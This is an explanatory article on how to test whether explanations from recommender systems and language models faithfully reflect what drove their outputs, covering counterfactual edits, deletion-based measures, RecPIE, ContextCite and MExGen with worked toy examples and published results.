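A faithful explanation also may not need to match the user's tastes. If the recommender relied on a blockbuster that the user watched once with friends, the explanation should mention it. The filter removes such films before ACCENT can use them, so it probably makes the explanations more plausible but somewhat less faithful.

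### Edited histories may fit no real user

Varasteh and colleagues imagine a science fiction fan who learns that *Interstellar* would not have been recommended without *Star Wars*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in their history. The fan might reply that only someone with very different tastes would have watched none of the four. This is also a problem for testing, because a recommender's response to such an unusual history may be weak evidence of how it treats real ones.

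Černý and colleagues measure how realistic an edited history is by estimating its likelihood under the training data. On Yelp reviews, they compared three ways of searching for an edit that pushes an item out of the top K:

| Search | Average log-likelihood (higher is more realistic) | Average size of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores realism | −103.2 | 1.65 |
| Rewards realism | −89.1 | 2.71 |
| Requires at least the median likelihood of real histories | −78.3 | 4.16 |

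More realistic histories needed larger edits, and we learn less about any single item from a larger edit. However, the size of the edits varied a lot from case to case, especially with the strictest search.

Readers may not care much about realism. Černý and colleagues asked 20 people to rate explanations for cash-back offers based on their own card payments. Of the five versions, they gave the highest ratings to one that ignored realism, which scored significantly better than three of the others. It also named the fewest merchants, about three on average, and respondents said they preferred short explanations.

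Better search methods can partly solve this problem by finding realistic edits where they exist. But if practically every science fiction fan has seen *Star Wars*, no method can produce a realistic viewing history for a fan who hasn't.

### Whose reasons should the explanation give?

Many services use one model to rank items and a language model to write the explanations. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives the example of a system that recommends *The Bourne Identity* because people who liked James Bond and *Mission Impossible* also liked it. An explanation that says the film was chosen for its spy protagonist may describe the film accurately and appeal to the user, but it misdescribes the system, which compared users rather than plots.

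The system that writes an explanation may have no information about how the ranker chose the item. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, used a recommender that finds films by following links in a database, for example from *Interstellar* to the genre "drama film" and then to *Dark Water*. They asked a language model to explain the recommendations, and gave it the path of links only some of the time. When it had neither the path nor the user's history, it invented a favourite genre or films that the user had supposedly watched.

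In a study with 216 participants, such invented explanations got the highest average rating of the five types tested, 3.63 out of 5. Explanations that used only the true path got the lowest, 3.12. Length may account for part of the gap, since the path explanations were the shortest and participants generally rated longer explanations higher. Even so, participants did not rate explanations higher for being faithful to the ranker.

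Some systems train the model that writes explanations on customer reviews. Sani and Meskin (2025), in *FIRE*, found that existing explanations of recommendations were often only weakly aligned with the recommender's predictions, and criticised treating reviews as the correct explanations. A review explains why a customer liked a product, which may not be why the recommender suggested it. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) therefore measures "model-side" faithfulness separately from "user-side" faithfulness (agreement with the reasons consumers report).

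The counterfactual edit test makes it easy to confuse the ranker with the model that writes the explanation. Suppose a tester inserts a film into the history, the ranker's top item changes, and the new explanation mentions the film. If the writer also receives the history, it may pass the test only because the film's title was in its prompt, without any information about what the ranker did with the film. If the writer doesn't receive the history, it can name the film only by luck, so a failure may show only that the writer wasn't given the history.

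Giving the writer the ranker's path or influence scores would help, and doing so is an engineering task. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) goes further and uses written guidelines in the recommendation process, which ties what the user reads more closely to what guided the decision. But a tester still has to choose whether to test what influenced the ranking or what influenced the wording of the explanation. To test the ranking, the tester must edit the ranker's input and compare the explanation with the resulting changes in the ranking. Editing only the writer's prompt shows what influenced the wording, which could change completely while the list of films stays the same.

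## Which tests have been used for recommenders instead?

Most tests for recommenders still edit the ranker's input, but they measure how far the recommended item's score or rank moves instead of checking for a flip.

### The gap to the strongest rival

Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, proposed a measure for explanations that list items from the user's history. The tester deletes all the listed items from the training data, retrains the recommender and calculates:

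counterfactual proximity = score of the highest-scoring other item − score of the recommended item

A positive value means that the recommended item has lost first place. A negative value shows how far ahead it still is, so −0.1 is a better result for the explanation than −0.5. These are the values for X in the toy example, where no retraining is necessary:

| Films cited | Score of X without them | Counterfactual proximity |
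|---|---|---|
| The comedy | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| S1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| S1, S2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| S1, S2, S3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A flip test would fail all of the first three citations, although S1 and S2 mattered and the comedy didn't, but this measure distinguishes them. It still favours long citations, and listing the whole history ties for the highest value, so it is only useful for comparing explanations of the same length. Yao and colleagues used three films throughout their study.

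The formula can mislead in two ways. It measures the gap after the deletion, not the change in the gap, so a film that was barely ahead before the deletion gets a high value even if the cited films had no effect. Subtracting the original gap would solve this. The formula also treats the deleted films as possible recommendations, because the retrained model has no record that the user watched them. If the model then ranked the comedy first, an explanation that cited the comedy would get a positive value even though the score of X hadn't changed.

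Yao and colleagues also tried a version that takes less computation than full retraining. It updates only the model's representation of the one user and leaves everything the model has learned about the films unchanged.

They checked both versions against human ratings. They surveyed 400 people and excluded 16 who failed quality checks. Each of the 12 questions showed nine popular films as an imaginary viewing history, a recommendation from a matrix factorization model, and an explanation that named three of the nine films. Respondents rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. These are some of the correlations between the average ratings and the full measure, compared with two simple alternatives:

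| Does the explanation ... | Counterfactual proximity | Similarity of the films in the model | Shared genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| help you understand why we recommend this film? | 0.444 | 0.313 | 0.355 |
| help you know more about the film? | 0.463 | 0.262 | 0.294 |
| convince you to watch it? | 0.341 | 0.239 | 0.220 |
| help you understand how the system works? | 0.370 | 0.213 | 0.455 |

The version that needs less computation did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.419 on the first question. But each correlation covers only 12 explanations, so the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. The explanation with the highest counterfactual proximity got a better average rating than the one with the lowest, 4.12 against 3.57 on the first question. This difference is highly significant across respondents, but it apparently comes from one explanation of each kind, and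 the two explanations involve different films.

Even a large and reliable correlation would not validate the measure as a test of faithfulness, because human ratings measure plausibility. For example, shared genres (last row of the table) were the best predictor of whether people thought an explanation helped them understand how the system works, and several respondents wrote that the matching genres made sense to them. But the system was a matrix factorization model that had learned from ratings, not genres.

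### Deleting films in order of importance

Many explanation methods give every film in the history an importance score. A tester can then delete the most important film first, then the next, and watch what happens to the recommendation. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, use four measures of this kind, where *k* is the number of films taken from the top of the importance list:

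DEL(*k*) = score without the top *k* films / original score

INS(*k*) = score with only the top *k* films / original score

POS(*k*) = 1 if the item is still in the top-K list without the top *k* films, otherwise 0

CDCG(*k*) = 1 / log₂(1 + rank without the top *k* films)

Lower values are better for every measure except INS. CDCG is 1 if the item stays in first place and 0.63 if it drops to second, so it reflects small changes in rank that don't affect POS. DEL and INS are closely related to the classification measures. If the recommender's score replaces the label's probability, DEL is 1 − (comprehensiveness / original score) and INS is 1 − (sufficiency / original score).

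Barkan, Bogina and colleagues introduced the older version of these tests in 2024. It keeps deleting films in fixed steps and averages the results, which gives the area under a curve. These are the averages for three ways of ordering the toy history, with POS calculated for a list of one film:

| Order of deletion | Average DEL | Average POS |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S3, S4, comedy | 0.38 | 0.4 |
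| S1, S2, comedy, S3, S4 | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| Comedy, S1, S2, S3, S4 | 0.56 | 0.6 |

DEL ranks the three orders correctly. POS doesn't distinguish the last two, because it is still a series of flip tests and X loses first place after the fourth deletion in both. All orders that put the comedy last get the same values, as they should, because the four space films mattered equally. If a film scores 1.0 for everyone, DEL stays at 1 in every order, which shows that the history had no effect on the film's score.

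So tracking the score solves several of the problems with flips, but it tests a complete ranking of the history, while the user usually sees an explanation naming two or three films.

### Why researchers switched to fixed lengths

Barkan and colleagues list three weaknesses of the older tests. The tests delete a percentage of the history at each step, they don't control the length of the explanation, and they mix items that support the recommendation with items that count against it. Deleting by percentage is a problem because histories vary so much in length. With ten steps, the first step removes nine or ten films for the average user of MovieLens-1M, but for a user with five purchases it would remove half an item.

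In 2025, Baklanov and colleagues proposed measuring the effect at a few fixed lengths instead. Barkan and colleagues applied both versions to the same recommenders. These are results for a variational autoencoder on MovieLens-1M, where POS refers to a list of five films:

| Explanation method | Average POS, older version | POS, 2 films deleted | POS, 4 films deleted | INS, 2 films kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
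| SPINRec | 0.189 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 3.626 |
| FIA | 0.234 | 0.921 | 0.752 | 2.002 |
| LXR | 0.348 | 0.983 | 0.906 | 2.823 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.412 | 0.976 | 0.906 | 2.807 |
| ACCENT | 0.483 | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.998 |
| SHAP | 0.602 | 0.994 | 0.978 | 0.617 |

Barkan and colleagues propose SPINRec. FIA estimates each item's influence with calculus instead of deleting the item, and cosine similarity picks the films in the history that most resemble the recommended one.

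The older version separates the methods clearly, but much of the difference comes from deleting far more films than any user would read about. At two films, POS ranges only from 0.90 to 0.99. Even the best method leaves the recommended film in the top five for 90% of users, as expected given how many removals a flip usually takes. Barkan and colleagues left single-film explanations out of their main results because the values were unstable and hardly distinguished the methods. POS is therefore least informative at the most realistic explanation lengths. DEL has more room to vary, but SPINRec and FIA score almost the same on it at two films (0.808 and 0.810).

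The INS column is harder to interpret. If two films were just enough to preserve the recommended film's score, the ratio would be 1. SPINRec's 3.6 means that the film scores far higher with two films in the history than with all of them. Perhaps the other films lowered its score, or perhaps the recommender makes more extreme predictions from such a short history. Either way, the measure counts this increase as better preservation. ACCENT ranks near the bottom with an average of 0.998. That would be close to perfect if the aim were to preserve the score, although individual ratios could still be well above or below 1.

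### When the test also picks the explanation

SPINRec calculates importance by comparing the user with somebody else. It starts from another user's history, changes it gradually into the real one, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each film along the way:

importance of a film = (*x* − *z*) × average slope of the score along the path

Here *x* is 1 if the user has watched the film and 0 if not, and *z* is defined the same way for the other user. The importances add up to the difference between the two users' scores for the recommended item.

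In the toy example, the slope is 0.2 for each space film and 0 for the comedy. If the other user has watched nothing, each of the four space films gets 0.2, and together they account for the 0.8 difference between 0.9 and 0.1. If the other user has watched S3 and S4, *x* − *z* is 0 for both, so only S1 and S2 get credit. "Because you watched S1 and S2" then correctly explains why X scores higher for this user than for the other one, but it is incomplete as an account of everything that contributed to the score. Few real services state which comparison their explanations use.

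A film that only the other user has watched can also receive importance, because *x* − *z* is −1. Barkan and colleagues consider this a strength, since modern recommenders also respond to what people haven't watched. But their tests can't confirm it directly, because they delete films from the history and never add any.

SPINRec repeats the calculation with several other users as starting points, typically about ten, and keeps the set of importances that does best on one of the removal measures. It beats the other methods on removal measures, but this is less surprising given that it uses one of them to select its importances. A version with a single fixed starting point and no selection got an average POS of 0.236 on the variational autoencoder, slightly worse than FIA's 0.234. This version drops both the sampled users and the selection, so we can't tell which produced the improvement. Averaging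 the ten sets instead of selecting the best would have helped separate the two effects.

Selecting films by the test is legitimate, because deleting them does lower the item's rank. But a good result is then evidence that the search found influential films, not independent evidence that the measure captures faithfulness.

### Reversing the order

Nguyen and colleagues include a useful control in their benchmark from April 2026. They delete the films once from the most to the least important and once in the reverse order. In both cases, they record the share of steps at which the recommended item is still on the list. A good explanation should have a low value in the first case and a high value in the second. These are the results for matrix factorization and a list of three:

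| Explanation method | Amazon fashion: most important first | Amazon fashion: least important first | MovieLens-1M: most important first | MovieLens-1M: least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-RS | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.600 |
| SHAP | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.498 |
| ACCENT | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.189 | 0.545 |
| LXR | 0.116 | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.496 |

On MovieLens-1M, all four methods clearly distinguish important films from unimportant ones. On Amazon, where histories are short, LIME-RS and ACCENT do no better than their own reversed lists. With so few items, almost any deletion removes the recommendation, so their values of about 0.15 would look excellent without this control.

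The control also affects which method looks best. On MovieLens-1M, LXR has the lowest value when the most important films are removed first, but LIME-RS has a larger difference between the two orders (0.45, compared with 0.36 for LXR).

The results also depend on the recommender. On the Amazon data, LXR did well with matrix factorization and the variational autoencoder, but LIME-RS was far ahead with DiffRec, which generates recommendations by gradually removing noise. A developer therefore can't assume that an explanation method with a high published ranking will be faithful to a different recommender.

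### Testing whole lists

Most earlier studies explained one recommended item at a time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is too narrow because services show lists, and a method that explains single items well may not explain a whole list well. They also found that, with user histories as the input, items further down the list were easier to displace than the top one. A test that covers only the top item therefore probably gives different results from one that averages over the list.

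The two kinds of test mostly agreed. LXR had the best results for both on most measures, and the order of the other methods changed little. The clearest exception was CLEAR, a method for recommenders that work on the network of all users and items. On Amazon, it displaced 63% of individual items from the top three, the second-best result. When it had to displace all three items with a single edit, its score was 37%, the worst of any method. CLEAR ran out of memory on the two larger datasets, so it is not known whether this weakness is general.

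The evidence for this agreement is also weaker than it looks. Three of the methods name specific films to delete from a user's history, but two of them, PRINCE and ACCENT, don't support explanations of whole lists in that form, so LXR was the only method of this kind in the whole-list test. The best argument for testing whole lists is probably that a user who asks "why am I seeing these films?" is asking about the list. This would hold even if the two tests always ranked the methods identically.

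### Mentioned and unmentioned places

These tests need an importance score or a list of items, but a free-text explanation has neither. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* handles this by searching the text for names. Its system, RecPIE, predicts how a Google Maps user would rate a place. The language model Llama 3.1 8B writes one reason the user might like the place and one reason they might not. These texts usually refer to places the user has visited.

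The test removes one mentioned place from the history and records how far the predicted rating moves in either direction. It then does the same for a randomly chosen place that the explanation didn't mention. After averaging over places and users, it calculates:

ratio = average change for mentioned places / average change for unmentioned places

A ratio above 1 means that the mentioned places had more influence. RecPIE scored 1.71, and the four systems compared with it scored between 1.04 and 1.49.

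This is a sensible extension of the removal test to free text, and it doesn't require a flip. But the ratio can be well above 1 even when the explanation omits much of what mattered. In the toy example, "because you watched S1 and S2" leaves out half of the films that mattered. Removing either cited film lowers the score by 0.2. Removing one of the uncited films (S3, S4 or the comedy) lowers it by an average of (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.133. The ratio is therefore 0.2 / 0.133 = 1.5.

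| Films cited | Average change, cited | Average change, uncited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, comedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| S1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
| S1, S2 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 1.5 |
| S1, S2, S3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | 0.2 | 0 | no finite value |

The ratio rises as the explanation becomes more complete and falls if the explanation cites the comedy. But it also depends on how many irrelevant films are in the history. The same explanation, which omits S3 and S4, would score 6 if the user had watched ten comedies instead of one, because the uncited films would have an average effect of 0.4 / 12 = 0.033. It would score 1 if the user had watched no comedies.

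For RecPIE, a ratio of 1.71 means that removing an unmentioned place still changed the prediction 58% as much, on average, as removing a mentioned one. In one published example, a user has visited ten places, and RecPIE predicts a high rating for a coffee shop called Red Rock Coffee. By the test's rule, RecPIE's two texts mention four of the ten places. If the average ratio applied to this user, the six unmentioned places would account for almost half of the total change from removing places one at a time.

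The same example shows a weakness in the matching, which counts a place as mentioned only if its full name appears in the text. The explanation refers to "QBB", but the full name in the user's history is "QBB - Quality Bourbons & Barbecue", so the test would count this place as unmentioned. Such errors make the two groups more alike and probably lower the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't measure the direction of the effect. If RecPIE cited a visit as a reason to expect a high rating, and removing that visit raised the predicted rating, the explanation would still get credit. RecPIE's 1.71 is also hard to compare with the other four systems' ratios, because each system predicts its own ratings. The tests of SPINRec and its rivals, by contrast, compared explanations of the same recommender.

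### What holding the explanation fixed does

RecPIE feeds its explanations back into the recommender. A small language model converts both texts into numbers, and the recommender uses these alongside its representations of the user, the place and the user's history. During training, the model that writes the explanations gets a higher reward the closer the predicted rating is to the real one.

A visited place can therefore influence the prediction directly, as part of the history, and indirectly, through what the explanation says about it. The removal test deletes a place from the history but keeps the original explanation. When it deletes the bubble tea shop Tea Era, for example, the recommender still receives a text that compares Red Rock Coffee with "places like Tea Era". The test thus measures only the direct effect, in the sense of the mediation analysis that Zaman and Srivastava applied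 to planted cues.

This could distort the ratio considerably. Suppose that a mentioned place changes the rating by 0.1 directly and by another 0.3 through the explanation, while an unmentioned place changes it only directly, by 0.1. The ratio would be 1 with the explanation held fixed, although the mentioned place's total effect is four times as large.

The error could also be in the other direction. The language model might infer that a user loves coffee from visits to two coffee shops but name only one of them. The test would then miss the unnamed shop's effect on the prediction through the explanation. Mentioned places presumably affect the text more than unmentioned ones, so 1.71 is more likely to be too low than too high, but the published results can't show which it is. The indirect effect through the explanations is probably not negligible, because on three other datasets the recommender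 gave the two explanations 30% to 40% of its total attention, though attention weights are an unreliable guide to influence.

For a recommender that doesn't read its own explanations, holding them fixed makes no difference. The comparison between systems may therefore use the direct effect for some and the total effect for others.

A second test does generate a new explanation after each edit. It replaces one place in the user's history with a place that another user visited, then measures how much the predicted rating and the explanation each change. The score is the correlation between these two changes. RecPIE scored 0.798, just below the 0.801 for TallRec, a recommender built on a language model. The lowest of the five scores was 0.644.

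For RecPIE, this correlation is hard to interpret because the test measures changes in the explanation with the same text encoder that passes the explanation to the recommender. If the text changes a lot, the recommender receives a very different input, so the rating is likely to change too. The correlation would be high even if the explanations were false, as long as the recommender responded to them. It is therefore evidence of causal faithfulness (the prediction depends on the text), but it is little help in judging whether the text describes how the history affected the prediction.

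### A stable explanation can be unfaithful

Another approach is to add noise to the user's history, such as an accidental click, and check whether the explanation stays the same. Stability is desirable in a product because users would be puzzled if one stray click changed the reasons for all their recommendations. But an explanation can be stable without being faithful, or the reverse.

The explanation "Because you enjoy good films" is perfectly stable, since it fits every history, but it doesn't identify anything that affected the ranking. A system that cited S1 and S2 today and S3 and S4 tomorrow would look unstable, although the two explanations are equally accurate and equally incomplete.

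Whether an explanation should change depends on how the edit affected the ranker's output. If the stray click adds a second comedy to the toy history, the score of X stays at 0.9 and there is no reason for the explanation to change. If it adds a fifth space film, the score rises to 1.1, and an explanation that listed all four space films would have to list five to remain complete. A test that treats both clicks as noise would give a system a higher score for leaving out the fifth film. RecPIE's second test avoids this mistake by comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the prediction, though its result is hard to interpret for other reasons.

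### Agreement with reviews and common sense

Explanations of recommendations are easy to compare with customer reviews, and much of the evaluation in this field relies on such comparisons. One measure in the RecPIE study is coverage, the share of topics in the customer's review that the explanation also mentions. In one example, a review of Red Rock Coffee mentions working, socialising, the sense of community and the unusual atmosphere. RecPIE's explanation covers three of these four topics, scoring 0.75, and a rival system's covers one, scoring 0.25.

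Reviews can also be used to check an explanation's factual consistency, meaning whether its claims are true of the product. If an explanation praises a hotel's pool and several guests report that it has none, the explanation fails. This is worth checking, but a true explanation can still be unfaithful, because a hotel can have an excellent pool that played no part in the recommendation.

Neither check involves editing the ranker's input or looking at how its output changes. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* itself calls agreement with reviews an imperfect substitute, because a review describes what the visit was like, not why the person went.

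The study also uses the REASONER benchmark, in which consumers state their own reasons. These are better evidence of why people choose things. RecPIE again had the highest coverage, at 0.298 compared with 0.282 for the next best system, but a consumer's reasons for choosing an item may differ from the recommender's reasons for suggesting it.

Checking explanations against common sense can also be misleading. In one check, the researchers picked four recommendations with seemingly obvious reasons, such as a Japanese restaurant for someone who had recently visited a sushi bar and a ramen shop. An explanation passed if it mentioned at least one of the obvious places. RecPIE and the four models it was compared with passed every time. One of those models was PETER, whose ratio of 1.04 in the removal test suggests that the places it mentions matter hardly more than the others. The check works only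 if the recommender's reasons are the ones a person would guess, and a test of faithfulness is supposed to establish what those reasons are.

### Letting the ranker use only the cited evidence

A developer can also try to make the explanation faithful by design. One part of the system selects a few items from the history, the ranker receives only these items, and the service shows them to the user as the explanation. Luo and colleagues apply a similar idea to questions for language models by deleting every concept that an explanation didn't credit.

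The guarantee covers only the ranking step. Nothing outside the cited items can affect that step if the ranker has no other information about the user. RecPIE doesn't meet this condition, because its recommender receives the user's full history as well as the explanations.

Even a strict design leaves two gaps. First, the part that selects the evidence usually has access to the user's whole history. It might pick S1 and S2 because of something else in that history, and the user would never find out. A tester could look for this influence by editing the uncited films and checking whether the selection changes.

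Second, the ranker may not use the evidence it receives, as with the film that scores 1.0 for everyone. The design prevents uncited items from influencing the ranking step, but it doesn't guarantee that the cited items had any influence, so a removal test on them is still necessary.

The restriction can also make recommendations worse. Suppose a third film, Z, scores 0.6 for everyone. With the full history, X scores 0.9 and comes first. If the ranker receives only S1 and S2, X drops to 0.5 and Z comes first. With three space films, X would score 0.7 and come first again. The loss depends on how much evidence the ranker needs, and the toy user's taste for space films is spread over four items that each contribute a little. Longer citations would reduce the loss but bring back the long lists that users don't want to read.

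## How can the effect of an edit be measured when the output is free text?

The toy recommender always gives X the same score for the same history. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer to the same prompt can vary, and almost any edit to the prompt changes the wording of a long answer. If a tester deletes a sentence from a patient's notes and the wording of the model's advice changes, that change alone is not evidence that the sentence mattered.

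Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The wording differs, but both recommend the same treatment. A tester therefore needs to measure how much the answer changed and know how much it would have changed without the edit.

### Turning a change in text into a number

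One option is to track the probability of the original answer. The tester gives the model the edited input, followed by the answer it wrote for the unedited input, and records how likely the model was to write each token of that answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average the logarithms:

score = (1/ℓ) × Σ log *p*(token *t* of the original answer | earlier tokens of that answer, edited input)

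Here ℓ is the number of tokens in the answer. If the edit removed something the answer depended on, the score should fall. The model doesn't write a new answer, so sampling adds no noise. But the tester needs access to token probabilities, and the score covers only one wording of the answer.

It also isn't obvious which answer to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) samples 500 answers to a prompt and explains the most frequent one. This works for short answers, but long answers hardly ever match word for word.

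The tester can compute embedding similarity from the text of the answers alone. A helper model converts each answer into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the tester compares the lists. This method handles paraphrases well, but it can miss a small change in wording that reverses the meaning.

A tester can also have a judge, usually another helper model, check whether a chosen property of the answer has changed, such as whether it recommends radiation. This turns the text back into a label, so the flip tests apply again. The judge misses any change the tester didn't ask about, such as a different dose, and it can make mistakes.

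These measures can disagree about which of two edits mattered more. Suppose a model can give only three answers, with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Unedited notes | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| "We advise against targeted radiation therapy" | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

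The original answer was the first one. Suppose also that its embedding similarity is 0.97 to the second answer and 0.90 to the third. The measures then give these results:

| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the log probability of the original answer | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Fall in average similarity to the original answer | 0.003 | 0.060 |
| Change in the probability of recommending radiation | +0.12 | −0.70 |

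Measured by log probability, edit A had the larger effect, but it mostly changed the model's preferred wording, whereas edit B reversed the advice. Embedding similarity ranks the edits correctly, but the reversal lowers it by only 0.06, which is easy to dismiss. The judge gives the clearest result, but only because the tester asked the right question. If the tester had asked whether the answer *mentions* radiation, the judge would have found no change.

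### How much would the answer have changed anyway?

Rauba and colleagues compare two groups of answers, one sampled from the original prompt and one from the edited prompt. Their measure is the energy distance, which can be written as:

energy distance = 2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within the first group − average distance within the second group

The distances are between embeddings of the answers. If the edit had no effect, answers from different groups should be about as far apart as answers from the same group, so the difference should be close to zero. A significance test then shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

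Their edits replace one token at a time with a similar one. With 50 tokens, five replacements for each and 20 answers per prompt, the tester needs 5,020 answers, including 20 for the original prompt. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. They see this as confirmation that the model is stable, but a test with too few samples would give the same result.

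Showing that an edit changes the output more than sampling noise does is also not enough. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. Without the paraphrase for comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

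They then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama 3.1 models answered yes-or-no questions about patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the language more uncertain or more colourful. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had an effect larger than sampling noise. Twelve of those effects were no longer significant when the comparison was with a paraphrase.

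The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does. When paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, the smaller model changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home. When they changed 60% of the tokens, it changed 14% of its answers. A light edit would therefore seem to have little effect compared with a heavy paraphrase.

A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that gender had no effect. The repeated study used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter. But the test can detect strong effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did.

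Yang and colleagues note that the most sensitive measures in their study, which compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, don't suit open-ended text. A tester could still use their control with free text by sampling the first group of answers from paraphrased prompts and calculating the energy distance as before.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing edit-based tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because model outputs are random and sensitive to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. I think this is a good argument against tests that run each prompt once, but it is less convincing against tests with controls that measure both sources of variation.

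### ContextCite: removing random sets of sentences

An edit test measures the effect of one change. To check an explanation of a long answer, a tester would like a score for every part of the input. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate such scores for the documents or notes that a model receives with a question:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random set of sources, about half of them on average, and calculate the probability *p* of the original answer.
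3. Convert *p* into log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a linear formula.
4. Repeat this for other random sets, typically 32 to 256 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from the sources that were present:

predicted value = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the source's attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it can score more sources than there are runs, as long as only a few sources matter. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, two of which seemed to account for most of the effect.

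Removing many sources at once also helps with redundancy. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the converted probability falls by 4 only if both are missing. Removing them one at a time would give each a score of 0. If random sets are removed instead, the linear model gives each a score of about 2, ignoring the LASSO penalty. The scores add up to 4, the effect of removing both, but neither score measures the effect of removing that sentence alone, which is still 0.

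Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores in two ways. The top-*k* drop is a version of comprehensiveness for free text:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(answer | all sources) − log *p*(answer | all but the *k* highest-scoring sources)

The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the actual effects of random removals and the effects the scores predict. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat four simpler methods on three datasets and two models. One of the four, the average attention weight, came close for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

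Both evaluations use the probability of the original answer, which is also what ContextCite learns to predict, so they would not detect a sentence that affected only the wording. A more independent check used prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document. When the attack worked, the tester knew what had caused the answer, much as with a planted cue. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

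ContextCite can also score the sources for a single sentence of the answer. It keeps the earlier sentences fixed when it does this, which can hide a source's influence. Suppose a model writes, "The tumour is small. We suggest radiation." If the tester removes the tumour's size from the notes and scores the second sentence, the model still has that information from its own first sentence. The size may get a low score even though the recommendation depends on it.

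*Tokengeist* (2026) deals with a similar problem in long conversations with AI agents, where an early message can influence a late one through several others. It traces the output to its immediate sources, then those to their sources, and so on. Using ContextCite repeatedly in this way gave better results than using it once, on every measure and for all four models tested. But each call to ContextCite took 64 runs over the conversation, while attention-based methods took one.

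### MExGen: from sentences down to words

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first. It then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores those. For a text of 40 sentences with 20 words each, removing every word in turn takes 800 runs. Scoring the 40 sentences takes 40 runs, and splitting the top two into words takes at most 78 more (38 sentences and 40 words), for a total of at most 118. The risk is that a word in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

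MExGen can use several scoring methods. C-LIME fits a linear model, as ContextCite does, but removes only a few units at a time, so the edited text stays closer to the original. However, it will probably detect less of the influence of facts that the text repeats many times. L-SHAP measures a unit's effect when different combinations of its neighbours are missing.

The evaluation removed up to 20% of the tokens in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change, so high values are good. PartitionSHAP, from an existing software library, served as the comparison:

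| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM (news summaries) | DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM (news summaries) | Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD (questions) | Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

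All three models are old. C-LIME does better than PartitionSHAP in every row, but by a large margin only for DistilBart. Removing one unit at a time does worse than PartitionSHAP for Flan-UL2.

In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, attributions generally scored best when evaluated with the measure used to produce them. Those based on log probability did well on all three measures tested, so they recommend using log probability where it is available. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts by the embeddings of their words.

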